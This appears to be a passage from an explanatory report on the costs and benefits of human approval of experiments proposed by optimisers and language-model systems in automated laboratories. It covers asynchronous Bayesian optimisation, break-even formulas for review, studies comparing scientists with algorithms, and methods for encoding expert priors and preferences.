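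More pending experiments normally mean a larger $C$. To keep $C$ small, the laboratory can start with a set of experiments at the points where the surrogate is most uncertain. After that, a few missing results can't change the surrogate much, and the multiplier no longer depends on $B$. The uncertainties don't depend on the results, so the software can list the whole starting set in advance, and a reviewer can look at it before the campaign begins, when no instrument is waiting.

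Desautels and colleagues also tested batches of ten, repeating each test 100 times. On artificial functions, GP-BUCB trailed the one-at-a-time optimiser until the first batch of results came in, then did about as well. It also caught up on data about peptides for vaccine design. On data from electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in rats, GP-BUCB found the best electrode setting in roughly 40 of 100 runs, compared with 18 for the one-at-a-time optimiser. The team attributed this to the first batch, which GP-BUCB had to spread widely because it had no results to go on, which suggests that waiting for results can help an optimiser that tends to settle too early.

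Whether a laboratory should run other experiments while it waits for approval depends on whether it will run out of experiments or time first. *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling* (Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2017) studies a method that draws one plausible version of the unknown function from the surrogate and runs the experiment that looks best in that version. The paper compares running experiments one at a time, in batches where every machine waits for the slowest, and asynchronously, where each machine gets a new experiment as soon as it is free. For a given number of experiments, running them one at a time gives the best results. For a given number of hours, the order reverses, because the asynchronous method completes the most experiments and loses little by choosing new ones before earlier results arrive.

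In one of their tests, four graphics processors had two hours to tune an image classifier, with each trial taking between 4 and 16 minutes. Their method completed 56 to 68 trials when it ran them in batches and 80 to 88 when it ran them asynchronously. The asynchronous version found the best settings of any of the six methods compared. These trials were computer runs, but the same arithmetic applies to laboratory experiments. Four reactors whose runs last from one to three hours complete about 1.5 experiments an hour if each batch waits for its slowest run, and 2 an hour if each reactor starts a new run as soon as it finishes the last.

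Running approved experiments while others await approval can save time, even if the model has to propose experiments without the latest results. Suppose a laboratory with one reactor needs 30 one-hour experiments to reach a target yield when the model sees every result, and each experiment needs a four-hour approval. The campaign lasts about 150 hours. If the laboratory fills the wait with approved experiments and the older information means the model needs 20% more experiments, it runs 36 but finishes in about 40 hours. Waiting would be faster only if the older information meant the model needed more than about five times as many experiments. But if each experiment uses a gram of a compound that took months to make, running fewer experiments matters more than finishing sooner, and the laboratory should wait for the results.

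Larger batches bring diminishing returns. Contal, Buffoni and colleagues (2013), in *Parallel Gaussian Process Optimization with Upper Confidence Bound and Pure Exploration*, proved that if a batch of $K$ experiments costs no more than a single one, the upper bound on regret improves by a factor of about $\sqrt{K}$. Running 16 reactors in parallel therefore improves the bound about fourfold. Approval delays are also unpredictable, because reviewers have meetings and holidays. Verma, Dai and Low (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization under Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, extended the theory to random delays and showed that an optimiser can keep starting experiments and still reduce its average regret towards zero.

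Newer work suggests that the software may not need to account for pending experiments. Riegler, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Standard Acquisition Is Sufficient for Asynchronous Bayesian Optimization*, found that the ordinary upper confidence bound and expected improvement matched or beat methods built for asynchronous work, even with 20 experiments running at once. The asynchronous methods often placed new experiments too far from the pending ones and so explored too much.

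This is compatible with the warning that an unchanged ranking repeats the same experiment, because in asynchronous work at least one new result arrives before each choice, and that is usually enough to change the top of the ranking. Human review can remove this advantage. If a scientist comes in at 09:00 and releases ten proposals that the software drew up overnight from the same data, no result has arrived between choices, so the software needs a rule such as GP-BUCB's to keep the ten distinct. Riegler and colleagues tested their claim on simulations and software tuning, so a laboratory with noisy measurements would do well to check it on its own data.

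Materials laboratories have only begun to choose experiments asynchronously. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review, reports that synchronous batches are still more common. It describes a search for organic laser materials spread over several sites. The software updated its ranking whenever a result came in, and filled in plausible outcomes for experiments still under way.

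Some waits can't be filled with other experiments. The yeast system at Chalmers needed the result of one experiment before it could suggest the next compound. A laboratory with one furnace and one sample may have nothing else to run. In a campaign of ten experiments, having five results outstanding means choosing half of them with almost no results to go on.

### What a model's choices are worth in experiments

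To put a price on worse choices, one needs to know how much the model's good choices were worth to begin with. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, collected the published comparisons and sorted them by two measures. The acceleration factor compares how many experiments two strategies need to reach the same performance:

$$AF = \frac{n_{\text{ref}}}{n_{\text{AL}}},$$

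where $n_{\text{AL}}$ is the number needed when a model chooses (AL stands for active learning, which they use as a general term) and $n_{\text{ref}}$ the number needed by a reference strategy, most often random choice. If random choice takes 120 experiments to reach a certain yield and the model takes 20, the acceleration factor is 6. The enhancement factor compares the best results after the same number of experiments $n$:

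$$EF(n) = \frac{y^*_{\text{AL}}(n)}{y^*_{\text{ref}}(n)}.$$

If after 20 experiments the model's best yield is 80% and the best from random choice is 50%, the enhancement factor is 1.6.

Only about 40% of the 111 reviewed studies of self-driving laboratories had measured their performance directly. Acceleration factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tend to be higher when there are more variables to adjust. Enhancement factors reach 23 in one catalyst study but only 1.1 or 1.2 in several others. Much of that spread comes from the materials rather than the algorithms. If the best possible film conducts only twice as well as a typical one, no method can achieve an enhancement factor much above 2. The enhancement factor usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 40 to 80 for a recipe with four variables, and then declines as random choice catches up.

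An acceleration factor of 6 can mislead in a business case for two reasons. First, the factor depends on the target. In one study of 3D-printed structures, it was 18 when the target was the best design from a grid search and 56 when the target was the best design the model found. Second, most studies compare the model with random choice, and only a few with human experts, so a factor of 6 does not measure the model's advantage over a scientist.

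The acceleration factor compares numbers of experiments, so a comparison of time must also include the approval delay. In the earlier example, a four-hour approval made each cycle of a 15-minute measurement 17 times as long. A model with an acceleration factor of 6 that waits for approval every time would then take almost three times as long as random choice without approval, assuming that someone has agreed safe ranges for the random runs beforehand. Random choice would use six times as many samples. For the 20-hour cell culture, the same delay makes each cycle 1.2 times as long, so the model would still be five times as fast as random choice.

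A laboratory can use the same measure to find out how many more experiments it needs when its information is stale. Adesiji and colleagues describe retrospective benchmarking, in which a table of past experiments stands in for the laboratory and the software "runs" an experiment by looking up its result. A team could replay an old campaign twice, once with each result available immediately and once with results held back for as many rounds as approval usually takes. The ratio between the numbers of experiments the two replays need to reach the same target measures the effect of the delay. The test needs no bench time, but the software can choose only from experiments that someone has already done.

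### When better selection outweighs the delay

So far we have counted only the time that review takes. Suppose now that a model proposes 1,000 experiments, of which 50 would lead to a useful finding if the laboratory ran them. The reviewer approves 90% of those 50 and half of the other 950. That leaves 520 experiments, of which 45 are useful. Review has raised the useful share from 5% to 8.7%, a factor of 1.73.

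In general, if a share $p$ of proposals is good, and the reviewer passes a share $g$ of the good ones and $b$ of the bad ones, the number of findings per experiment changes by

$$F = \frac{g}{gp + b(1-p)}.$$

The discovery rate is throughput times the useful share. If approval multiplies the useful share by $F$, it raises the discovery rate as long as throughput falls by less than $1 - 1/F$. With $F = 1.73$, the break-even point is a 42% loss of throughput. The table gives more examples.

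| Good proposals, $p$ | Good ones passed, $g$ | Bad ones passed, $b$ | Factor $F$ | Loss of throughput at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 50% | 1.73 | 42% |
| 5% | 90% | 25% | 3.19 | 69% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 1.29 | 22% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 5% | 40% | 60% | 0.68 | Approval loses even without delay |

When good proposals are rare, $F$ is close to $g/b$, so a reviewer gains more by learning to spot bad proposals than by trying to save every good one. When half of the proposals are good, even a skilled reviewer can add little. A reviewer who passes good and bad proposals at the same rate leaves the useful share unchanged and only adds delay. A reviewer can do worse, for instance by rejecting exploratory runs because their predicted yields are low.

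These calculations apply when the laboratory can't run all the experiments the model proposes. To fill 100 slots a week, the reviewer in the first row has to read about 192 proposals, and the laboratory makes 8.7 findings instead of the 5 it would make without review. If the model can offer only 100 proposals a week and the laboratory could run them all, review leaves 52 experiments, which produce 4.5 findings. The laboratory saves 48 runs, which may be worthwhile if they are expensive, but loses a tenth of its discoveries.

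The replacements also have to be as good as the proposals they replace, which is unlikely when the model ranks its candidates. Suppose 5% of the top 100 are good but only 2% of lower-ranked candidates are. After review, the 100 slots yield 6.2 findings instead of 8.7, $F$ falls to 1.24, and approval produces a net gain only if throughput drops by less than 19%.

The speed-up formula from the timing section turns the break-even point into hours. If an experiment takes $E$ hours and nothing fills the wait of $D$ hours, approval pays when

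$$D < (F - 1)\,E.$$

With $F = 1.73$, approval is worthwhile if the wait is less than 73% of the execution time. That limit is almost 15 hours for a 20-hour cell culture and 11 minutes for a 15-minute measurement. A four-hour wait is therefore worthwhile for the culture. For the measurement, the same wait would be worthwhile only if review made the useful share more than 17 times as large, and if 5% of proposals are good, even a perfect reviewer could make it only 20 times as large.

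Being selective also lengthens the queue. If a bench runs five experiments an hour, a reviewer who approves everything has to review five proposals an hour to keep it full. If she approves only 52%, she has to review 9.6. If she can review ten an hour, the mean time to a decision rises from 12 minutes to 2.6 hours.

A busy reviewer is also likely to check less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer checks a draft closely only if the risk of an error is high enough to justify holding up everything else in the queue. When they made risky drafts more common, the queue grew, and the risk at which it made sense to start checking rose from about 11% to 33%. This is a prediction about a rational reviewer, not an observation of real ones. If the reviewer in the first row approved half of all proposals without reading them, she would pass 95% of the good ones and 75% of the bad ones, and $F$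 would drop from 1.73 to 1.25. A laboratory that measures its reviewers in a quiet month will therefore overestimate how much they contribute in a busy one.

A log of approved experiments isn't enough to work out $g$ and $b$, because it has no results for the proposals that the reviewer rejected. The laboratory has to run some of those too. The formula ignores accidents and what the model learns from misses. If an unsuitable reagent would disable the only reactor for two weeks in a 50-week year, a reviewer who catches it saves 4% of the year's throughput, which is enough to offset a small delay even if $F$ is exactly 1.

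## Testing whether scientists choose better than the model

An approval step is worth its delay only if the reviewer passes good proposals more often than bad ones. The pass rates used so far are invented. Hasib and colleagues conclude from their survey that current AI systems still depend on human judgement to frame problems, interpret results and assess risk. This conclusion describes how laboratories work now, but it doesn't show that scientists pick better experiments than the model does.

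Several teams have compared scientists with an optimiser or let the two choose experiments together. In some comparisons, people searched without a model, while in others they started a search that an algorithm finished, picked from a model's list or adjusted the laboratory's software. Most of the results predate 2025, when the algorithms usually started with no information about the subject, so these results provide little evidence about current language models.

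### The plasma-etching game

To make a computer chip, engineers etch tiny holes with plasma, an electrically charged gas. They need a recipe (a combination of pressure, power, gas flows, temperature and other settings) that gives a hole of the right shape. A trial on a real wafer costs more than $1,000, so they usually test about a hundred recipes out of trillions. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) turned this search into a game.

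The team, from the equipment maker Lam Research, replaced the wafer with a simulator. A player submitted a batch of one or more recipes, each with 11 settings, and got back six measurements and a picture of the simulated hole. Each recipe cost $1,000 and each batch another $1,000, in line with real costs. The player tried to meet the targets for all six measurements for the least money. About 0.003% of random recipes met them.

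Six process engineers with doctorates played, three seniors with more than seven years of experience and three juniors with less than one. They submitted about four recipes at a time, and in 95% of their choices they changed only one or two settings. The seniors spent about half as much as the juniors for the same progress. The engineers improved quickly at first, then struggled to meet all the targets at once. The winner, a senior, spent $105,000.

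The team then ran three versions of Bayesian optimisation, with different surrogate models, 100 times each to see whether they could beat that figure. Every run began with 32 random recipes and then tested one recipe at a time, and the team stopped it if its cost reached $105,000. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the engineer. The team let one losing run continue, and it met the targets at $739,000.

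Next, Kanarik and colleagues tried a strategy they call "human first–computer last". The algorithm received the winner's results up to one of five hand-over points, labelled A to E, instead of random recipes. The winner also narrowed the range of settings to search, but had no say after the hand-over. The table shows how often the algorithms beat $105,000 without help and with the least help.

| Starting data | Linear surrogate | Tree-structured Parzen estimator | Gaussian process |
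|---|---|---|---|
| 32 random recipes | Under 1% | 2% | 11% |
| Engineer's results up to A, narrower ranges | 20% | 43% | 42% |

Handing over to the algorithm at A was still more likely to raise the cost than to lower it. The cost fell as the hand-over moved from A to C, then rose towards E. When the Gaussian-process version took over at C, the median cost of meeting the targets, including the engineer's spending, was $52,000, about half what the engineer needed alone. By then the engineer had found a promising region. After C, the engineer was fine-tuning, and each new recipe cost as much as before but gave the algorithm little useful information.

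Part of the gain came from the narrower ranges. Random choice within them would have beaten the engineer about 13% of the time, compared with less than 0.2% in the full space. A laboratory can agree on such limits before a campaign starts, so that setting them doesn't delay any experiment.

The $105,000 is the cost of a single run by the best of six engineers, while the $52,000 is the median cost of 100 runs that all continued from that engineer's data. Nobody knew beforehand that C would be the best point to hand over. Kanarik and colleagues saw cost fall and then rise in the same way with other pairings of person and algorithm, but they don't yet know how to find the best point in advance. Kanarik told Semiconductor Engineering that handing over slightly too early or too late still saves money.

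The rules also put the unaided algorithms at a disadvantage. Their single-recipe batches cost $2,000 each, while an engineer who submitted four recipes together paid $1,250 per recipe. For $105,000, an engineer could try 84 recipes this way, and an algorithm could try about 68 if its 32 starting recipes counted as one batch. The engineers could also study the pictures, which the algorithms did not use.

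The simulator gave every player the same process and avoided the cost of real wafers, which would have been up to $31.5 million for the 300 unaided runs. It also removed the variation in real wafers, machines and instruments, which would have made the results hard to interpret. But dealing with that variation is part of an engineer's job. Nobody playing the game could spot a contaminated wafer or a faulty gauge, so the test doesn't measure how much a reviewer contributes by catching such problems. Kanarik and colleagues list noise and drift among the things that might move the best hand-over point. The simulator also followed known trends in etching, which the engineers had learned at work, so experience may have helped them more than it would with an unfamiliar process. Lam Research has begun using the method on real wafers, according to Semiconductor Engineering, but the article doesn't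 report any savings from that work.

No run tested an approval step, since the engineer either chose the recipes or had no say. The rising cost after C suggests that an engineer who overrules the algorithm during fine-tuning would often make things worse. Kanarik and colleagues expect engineers to find it hard to resist overruling it, because the algorithms changed many settings at once without explanation and tried exploratory recipes that looked like a waste of money.

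### Chemists and optimisers on real reactions

Shields and colleagues (2021) ran a similar contest with laboratory data in *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*. They measured the yield of a palladium-catalysed reaction under 1,728 combinations of conditions. Fifty chemists and engineers then competed against a Bayesian optimiser in an online game, searching for the best combination five experiments at a time. The players did better in the first batch because the optimiser chose its first experiments at random. By the third batch, the optimiser's results were better on average and more consistent.

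Even then, the optimiser searched a space that people had defined. According to *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future*, which describes the software, a chemist first picks the range of conditions based on similar reactions, knowledge of the mechanism and intuition. Another optimiser, LabMate.ML, starts with a random sample of 0.03% to 0.04% of the possible experiments. *Adaptive Optimization of Chemical Reactions with Minimal Experimental Information* reports that it was competitive with human experts in double-blind competitions, so neither side seems to have clearly won.

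Choosing from a model's list is closer to what a reviewer does, and Duros, Grizou and colleagues (2019) tested it directly in *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition*. They wanted to predict which mixtures would produce crystals of a very large molecule containing molybdenum and cerium. In each round, an algorithm listed 20 experiments, a person picked ten, and an automated platform ran them. The team discarded the other ten. Each run lasted ten rounds and produced 100 results.

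Duros and colleagues then trained a model on each run's results and checked how well it predicted the outcomes of 989 experiments. A model trained on the starting data, which were the same for everyone, was 66.5% accurate.

| Who chose the experiments | Runs | Accuracy after 100 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| A person, from the algorithm's list | 3 | 75.6% |
| The algorithm alone | 2 | 71.8% |
| People alone | 2 | 66.3% |

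The teams' lead over the algorithm amounts to about 38 more correct predictions out of 989. People working alone predicted about as well at the end as they had at the start. The score measures how well someone could predict crystallisation, so it doesn't show who would have discovered more.

It also isn't clear how much of the lead came from the chemists' judgement. The teams picked their batch of ten experiments from a list of twenty, which may have spread their experiments more widely. Picking ten of the twenty at random would have separated the two explanations, but no run did this, and nobody ran the experiments that the chemists turned down. With so few people, the result may also depend on who took part. In the group's earlier contest, *Human versus Robots in the Discovery and Crystallization of Gigantic Polyoxometalates*, the two human experimenters followed significantly different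 strategies. The algorithm beat them both on average, by 82.4% to 77.1%.

Human selection cost Duros and colleagues little time, because the crystals needed a night to grow anyway.

### People who adjusted the laboratory instead

A scientist can also improve a campaign without choosing any experiments. *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership* (Snapp, Verdier and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory at Boston University that printed small plastic structures, crushed them and measured how efficiently they absorbed energy. Software chose the shapes and materials by Bayesian optimisation, and people rarely picked an experiment by hand. After 25,387 experiments, of which 13,250 gave valid data, the best efficiency was 75.2%, compared with the previous record of 71.8%, held by balsa wood.

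The researchers watched the results and stepped in from time to time. They single out three changes.

| Around experiment | What people noticed | What they changed | Best efficiency before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,829 | The software scored samples at one fixed stress, which hid the reasons for a low score | They gave it each sample's highest efficiency and the stress at which it occurred | 45% and 55% |
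| 15,678 | Many plastic parts had the right weight but the wrong height, because removing them from a heated print bed could bend them | They cooled the parts before removal | 60% and 68% |
| 17,730 | The surrogate model predicted values that were too low for the best designs | They chose experiments with a model fitted only to data near the best design | 70.6% and 75.2% |

The rises after these three changes add up to 22.6 of the 30.2 points between 45% and 75.2%, but the study's design doesn't justify crediting people with all of that. No second campaign continued without the changes, and a record can only rise as experiments accumulate. Snapp and colleagues attribute some of the large jumps to luck, when the software happened on a good region. They also changed the materials, the permitted shapes and the acquisition function along the way. The evidence is strongest for the cooling, because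 bent parts would have given misleading results under any algorithm. Testing the effect of the two software changes would require running the old and new versions side by side from the same data. Snapp and colleagues say they were looking for better structures and did not set out to benchmark the laboratory.

At about 50 experiments a day, a person approving each one would have had to make a decision every half-hour, day and night. Snapp and colleagues think this would have made their pace impossible. All three changes came from looking at many results together, and a reviewer who saw one proposal at a time could easily have missed the pattern.

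### Choosing drug candidates from a ranked list

In drug discovery, language models now rank candidates for scientists to test. *Nature* published papers on two such systems, FutureHouse's Robin and Google's Co-Scientist, on 19 May 2026 (Nature Asia, 2026). Both papers report work with older models, so a current system might rank candidates better and leave a reviewer less to add.

In the preprint *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked their system for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin suggested looking for drugs that help cells at the back of the eye take up and clear debris. It listed 30 candidates, and a language-model judge ranked them by comparing them in pairs. The researchers tested the top five and found that one, Y-27632, increased the uptake. They gave the results back to Robin and tested ten drugs from its next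 list. Ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan, did better than Y-27632. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* names KL001 as a second hit. That makes three named successes among at least 15 candidates tested, all in cell cultures.

Ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold according to Robin's analysis software, but 1.75-fold according to a human analysis of the data.

Robin's results are weak evidence about human selection, because the researchers took the first five candidates in the model's order. The methods list 21 substances, five more than the two rounds account for, so some lower-ranked candidates may also have been tested. But Ghareeb and colleagues don't compare the hit rates of chosen and rejected candidates, a comparison needed to judge the selection.

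Expert opinion had also shaped the ranking. Ghareeb and colleagues asked experts to compare candidates in pairs and used the answers to write the judge's instructions. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten were also in the experts' top ten. When shown the same pair again, the judge repeated its choice 88% of the time and the experts 61%, compared with 50% by chance. If those experts then had to approve the list, they would mostly be checking it against their own preferences, which the judge had applied more consistently. But the judge could be consistent and still wrong, since it could make the same mistake every time.

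Experts had a larger part in selecting candidates for the leukaemia experiments mentioned earlier. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) report that several single drugs and combinations selectively killed leukaemia cells at doses patients could receive. This shows that the system and the experts could find working candidates together. Measuring what the experts added would also require running the same test on the candidates they passed over.

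Gottweis and colleagues also compared Co-Scientist with experts without lab experiments. Seven biomedical experts set 15 research problems and gave their own best guesses. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually scored higher than the experts' guesses, but the system's own automated tournament produced the scores. For 11 of the problems, the experts ranked the answers of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would average 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues call these ratings subjective, and they don't show whether an expert or the model is better at predicting what will work in the lab.

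### How far reviewers agree

If two qualified reviewers would often make different decisions about the same proposal, the outcome depends on which of them reviews it. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) showed pairs of molecules to 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis and asked which one they would rather take forward, collecting more than 5,000 answers.

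Choung and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $P_e$ the share expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In two preliminary rounds, it was 0.4 and 0.32 between chemists, and about 0.6 when the same chemist saw a pair again. If chance alone gives 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.4 means that two chemists agree on about 70% of pairs. They can't both be right about the other 30%, so their average accuracy is at most 85%. On the same scale, the experts who repeated 61% of their choices for Robin would score only about 0.2.

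The chemists judged quickly. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* explains that the question encouraged them to go by feeling and not spend long on it. A reviewer with assay data and half an hour might be more consistent. Choung and colleagues trained a model that predicted the chemists' preferences clearly better than guessing would. Its scores also separated approved drugs from molecules a computer had generated by combining atoms, although the approved drugs were larger, which may explain part of the difference. Nobody made and tested the preferred and rejected molecules, so the study measures agreement but not accuracy.

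### Running a share of the rejected proposals

A laboratory can measure its reviewers' accuracy by running some of the experiments they reject. The reviewer decides as usual, software picks a random share of the rejected proposals, and the laboratory runs these along with the approved ones. After enough runs, it compares the hit rates of the two groups. Proposals rejected for safety, legal or ethical reasons must be excluded from the random selection, so the test doesn't measure how much the reviewer contributes by preventing accidents.

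The team should define a hit before the first run, for instance as a yield above 70%. Whoever analyses the data shouldn't know which experiments the reviewer rejected, since the two analyses of ripasudil show how much an analyst's choices can matter. Rejected and approved experiments should run in the same weeks and on the same instruments. It also helps to compare proposals that the model ranked about equally. Otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything low on the list will get credit for the model's ranking. If the reviewer picks from a list, as in the crystallisation study, the fairest comparison is with random picks from the same list.

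Suppose the reviewer approves a share $a$ of proposals, and the hit rates are $h_a$ for approved and $h_r$ for rejected ones. The share of all proposals that are good is

$$p = a\,h_a + (1-a)\,h_r,$$

and the reviewer's pass rates for good and bad proposals are

$$g = \frac{a\,h_a}{p}, \qquad b = \frac{a\,(1-h_a)}{1-p}.$$

In the earlier example with 1,000 proposals, the reviewer approved 52%. The hit rate was 8.7% among the approved proposals and 1.0% among the rejected ones. From these figures we can recover the 5% share of good proposals and the pass rates of 90% for good proposals and 50% for bad ones. The ratio $h_a/p$, here 1.73, is the factor $F$ in the break-even formula.

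The number of runs needed depends on how large the difference is. The next table gives illustrative cases, with the last column showing the approximate number of runs needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Hit rate, approved | Hit rate, rejected | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 60 |
| 8.7% | 1.0% | 120 |
| 8.7% | 5.0% | 730 |

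The approved experiments take no extra slots, because the laboratory runs them anyway. If it has 100 slots a week and gives five of them to rejected proposals, it needs 24 weeks to test 120 of those proposals. In the table's second case, it would lose about nine of roughly 200 findings by doing so. At that rate, assessing a much weaker reviewer, as in the last row, would take almost three years, so the laboratory would have to set aside more slots.

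Small samples can still mislead. If 30 rejected experiments produce no hits, the true hit rate among rejected proposals could be as high as 10%. A result also applies only to the model that made the proposals, so the laboratory should repeat the test when it changes models.

For a slow drug project, 60 extra runs may be impractical, but a few may cost very little. Robin's developers tested their drugs on plates with 96 wells. They could have picked five candidates at random from the 25 that missed the first selection and tested them in the same assay as the top five, which would have needed only the compounds and some spare wells. Five results are too few to estimate a hit rate, but a company that did this in every project could pool the results.

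## Feeding expert knowledge into the optimiser

Even if tests show that a laboratory's reviewers have knowledge the model lacks, they don't necessarily have to review every experiment. In the earlier yield example, the software proposed a run at 120 °C although the catalyst decomposes at 110 °C. A chemist who knew this could reject the proposal when it came up, while the reactor sat idle. Alternatively, she could enter the catalyst's temperature limit into the software before the campaign began.

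Scientists can pass expert knowledge to the optimiser in several ways, some of which take far more of their time than others. Blocking feedback leaves the equipment idle until the scientist answers, whereas non-blocking feedback lets the software keep running and use any answer when it arrives.

### A belief stated once

The least demanding method asks the scientist a single question before the campaign: where is the best result likely to be? Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, turn the answer into a prior, a function $\pi(x)$ that is high where the user expects the optimum and low elsewhere. The software multiplies its acquisition function $a(x)$ by the prior, raised to a power that shrinks as the campaign goes on:

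$$a_n(x) = a(x)\,\pi(x)^{\beta/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of the current experiment and $\beta$ expresses the user's confidence. Any positive number raised to a power near zero is close to 1, so after enough experiments the software ranks candidates almost as it would without the advice. In their tests, Hvarfner and colleagues set $\beta$ to a tenth of the planned number of experiments.

The next table applies this to the yield example, where the upper confidence bound ranked 120 °C first. The chemist who knows about the catalyst gives priors of 0.6 to 90 °C, 0.3 to 70 °C and only 0.1 to 120 °C. All the numbers are invented. The campaign has 30 experiments, so $\beta$ is 3.

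| Candidate | Prior | Score without prior | Score in run 1 | Score in run 10 | Score in run 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 0.3 | 59 | 1.6 | 41 | 52 |
| 90 °C | 0.6 | 68 | 14.7 | 58 | 65 |
| 120 °C | 0.1 | 74 | 0.1 | 37 | 59 |

With the prior, 90 °C ranks first, and the laboratory avoids the run that gave 38%. The last two columns hold the model's predictions at their values before run 1 to isolate how the prior's influence fades, although in practice new results would change them. 120 °C would not return to first place until run 64, after the campaign has ended. If the chemist were wrong, perhaps because a new batch of catalyst tolerated the heat, the same prior could stop the laboratory from finding out.

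Hvarfner and colleagues tested the method on standard test functions and on tuning machine-learning software, not on laboratory work. For one image classifier, they built the prior from publicly available default settings. After four trials, the method had beaten the result ordinary Bayesian optimisation reached after 50. They also tried deliberately wrong priors, concentrated on the worst part of the search space. In tests of 100 trials, the method recovered to about the level of an ordinary optimiser. They warn that a large $\beta$ can reinforce what the user already believes, because the search then finds improvements only in the region the user favoured.

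The prior can also come from a statistical method instead of a person. *BioBO* (2025) uses the same fading formula to choose biological perturbation experiments, but takes its prior from enrichment analysis, which looks for groups of related genes that appear more often than expected by chance.

Few scientists think in probability distributions. Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HapBO*, let them state their beliefs in ordinary language. A language model translates the statement once into a fixed vocabulary, and a program converts that into a belief $\pi(x)$ between 0 and 1. The software then multiplies the acquisition function by

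$$M(x) = (1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\pi(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is the trust placed in the belief, at most 0.9. The multiplier therefore stays between 0.1 and 1 and doesn't fade. Whatever the belief, the chosen experiment has at least a tenth of the highest ordinary score available. Giroux and colleagues report better results in campaigns of only 12 to 20 experiments, on electrical stimulation of the brain and the design of solar plants.

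The damage a permanent belief can do depends on the acquisition function. Suppose a scientist favours a region where the best condition yields 60%, while the true best, 80%, lies where she set the belief to zero. The expected improvement of the 60% condition drops to almost nothing once the laboratory has measured it well, so the software eventually looks elsewhere. But the upper confidence bound of that condition stays near 60. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the true best would score only about 8 to 10, and the software might never try it.

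A belief stated once also can't include anything the scientist learns later. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) makes this criticism of ColaBO, another method that accepts a preference only at the start.

### Preferences between pairs of experiments

A chemist who can't say where the optimum lies may still be able to say which of two recipes looks better. In *Looping in the Human*, Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2023) build their method on such comparisons. They argue that people compare options more reliably than they give them numerical scores. They also point out that chemists often have information the model lacks, because the model usually works with a simplified description of each material.

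The usual way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every experiment a hidden preference score $r$ and assumes that the scientist prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The software adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the scientist's answers. If it calculates $r$ from the features of an experiment, such as temperature and solvent, it can also score experiments that the scientist has never seen.

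Adachi and colleagues begin with 100 randomly chosen pairs, which would take a chemist about half an hour at 20 seconds a pair. Experts may not want to spend that time on random combinations, many of which look hopeless. Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*, report that experts resist random selection on complex problems because there are so many samples to label. They therefore first ask the experts to mark promising ranges, then draw pairs only from those ranges. The search itself can still go outside them.

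A preference model can be no better than the judgements it is trained on, and the Novartis chemists agreed with each other on only about 70% of pairs. A laboratory should therefore record whose preferences the model has learned. It should also tell its experts which criterion to use when comparing recipes. If one expert chooses the recipe likely to give the higher yield and another chooses the one that is easier to make, the model will learn a mixture of the two criteria that matches neither expert's preferences.

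### Choosing from a short list

A prior or a preference model only shifts the ranking of candidate experiments, so the expert has no guaranteed say in any particular one. Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024), in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, raise this objection to priors and instead let the expert pick every experiment from a short list.

The list can't simply consist of the highest-scoring candidates, because these are often nearly identical. A chemist who has to choose between 89, 90 and 91 °C has no real choice. The software therefore goes through these steps:

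1. It finds the candidate $x^*$ with the highest acquisition score, as usual.
2. It searches for a set of alternatives with two aims, a high total score and a large difference between the candidates, including $x^*$.
3. From the sets that offer the best trade-offs between the two aims, it takes the one at the "knee", beyond which a little more of one aim costs a lot of the other.
4. It shows the expert the whole list with scores, predicted results and earlier experiments, and the laboratory runs the one that the expert picks.

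The measure of difference is the determinant of the candidates' covariance matrix, which contains the correlations the surrogate model predicts between their results. For two candidates with correlation $\rho$ and variances of 1, the determinant is $1 - \rho^2$. Two temperatures one degree apart might have a correlation of 0.99, which gives a determinant of 0.02. For two very different recipes with a correlation of 0.1, the determinant is 0.99.

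The expert can also propose some of the starting experiments, and the software then spreads the rest over the parts of the search space that those experiments leave empty. The expert has time to think about exact settings at this stage, whereas during the campaign they only have to pick from a few options.

Savage and del Rio Chanona simulated experts with complete knowledge, with none and with misleading ideas. They report that even with an uninformed expert, the method matched the regret of standard Bayesian optimisation. One likely reason is that the software builds the list from high-scoring candidates, so a poor choice does little harm. For the same reason, a very good choice may add less than it would in an unrestricted search.

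Savage and del Rio Chanona designed the choice so that an expert can make it quickly and remotely, but this shortens the wait only if the expert responds. A laboratory with enough free reactors could run the whole list without asking anyone.

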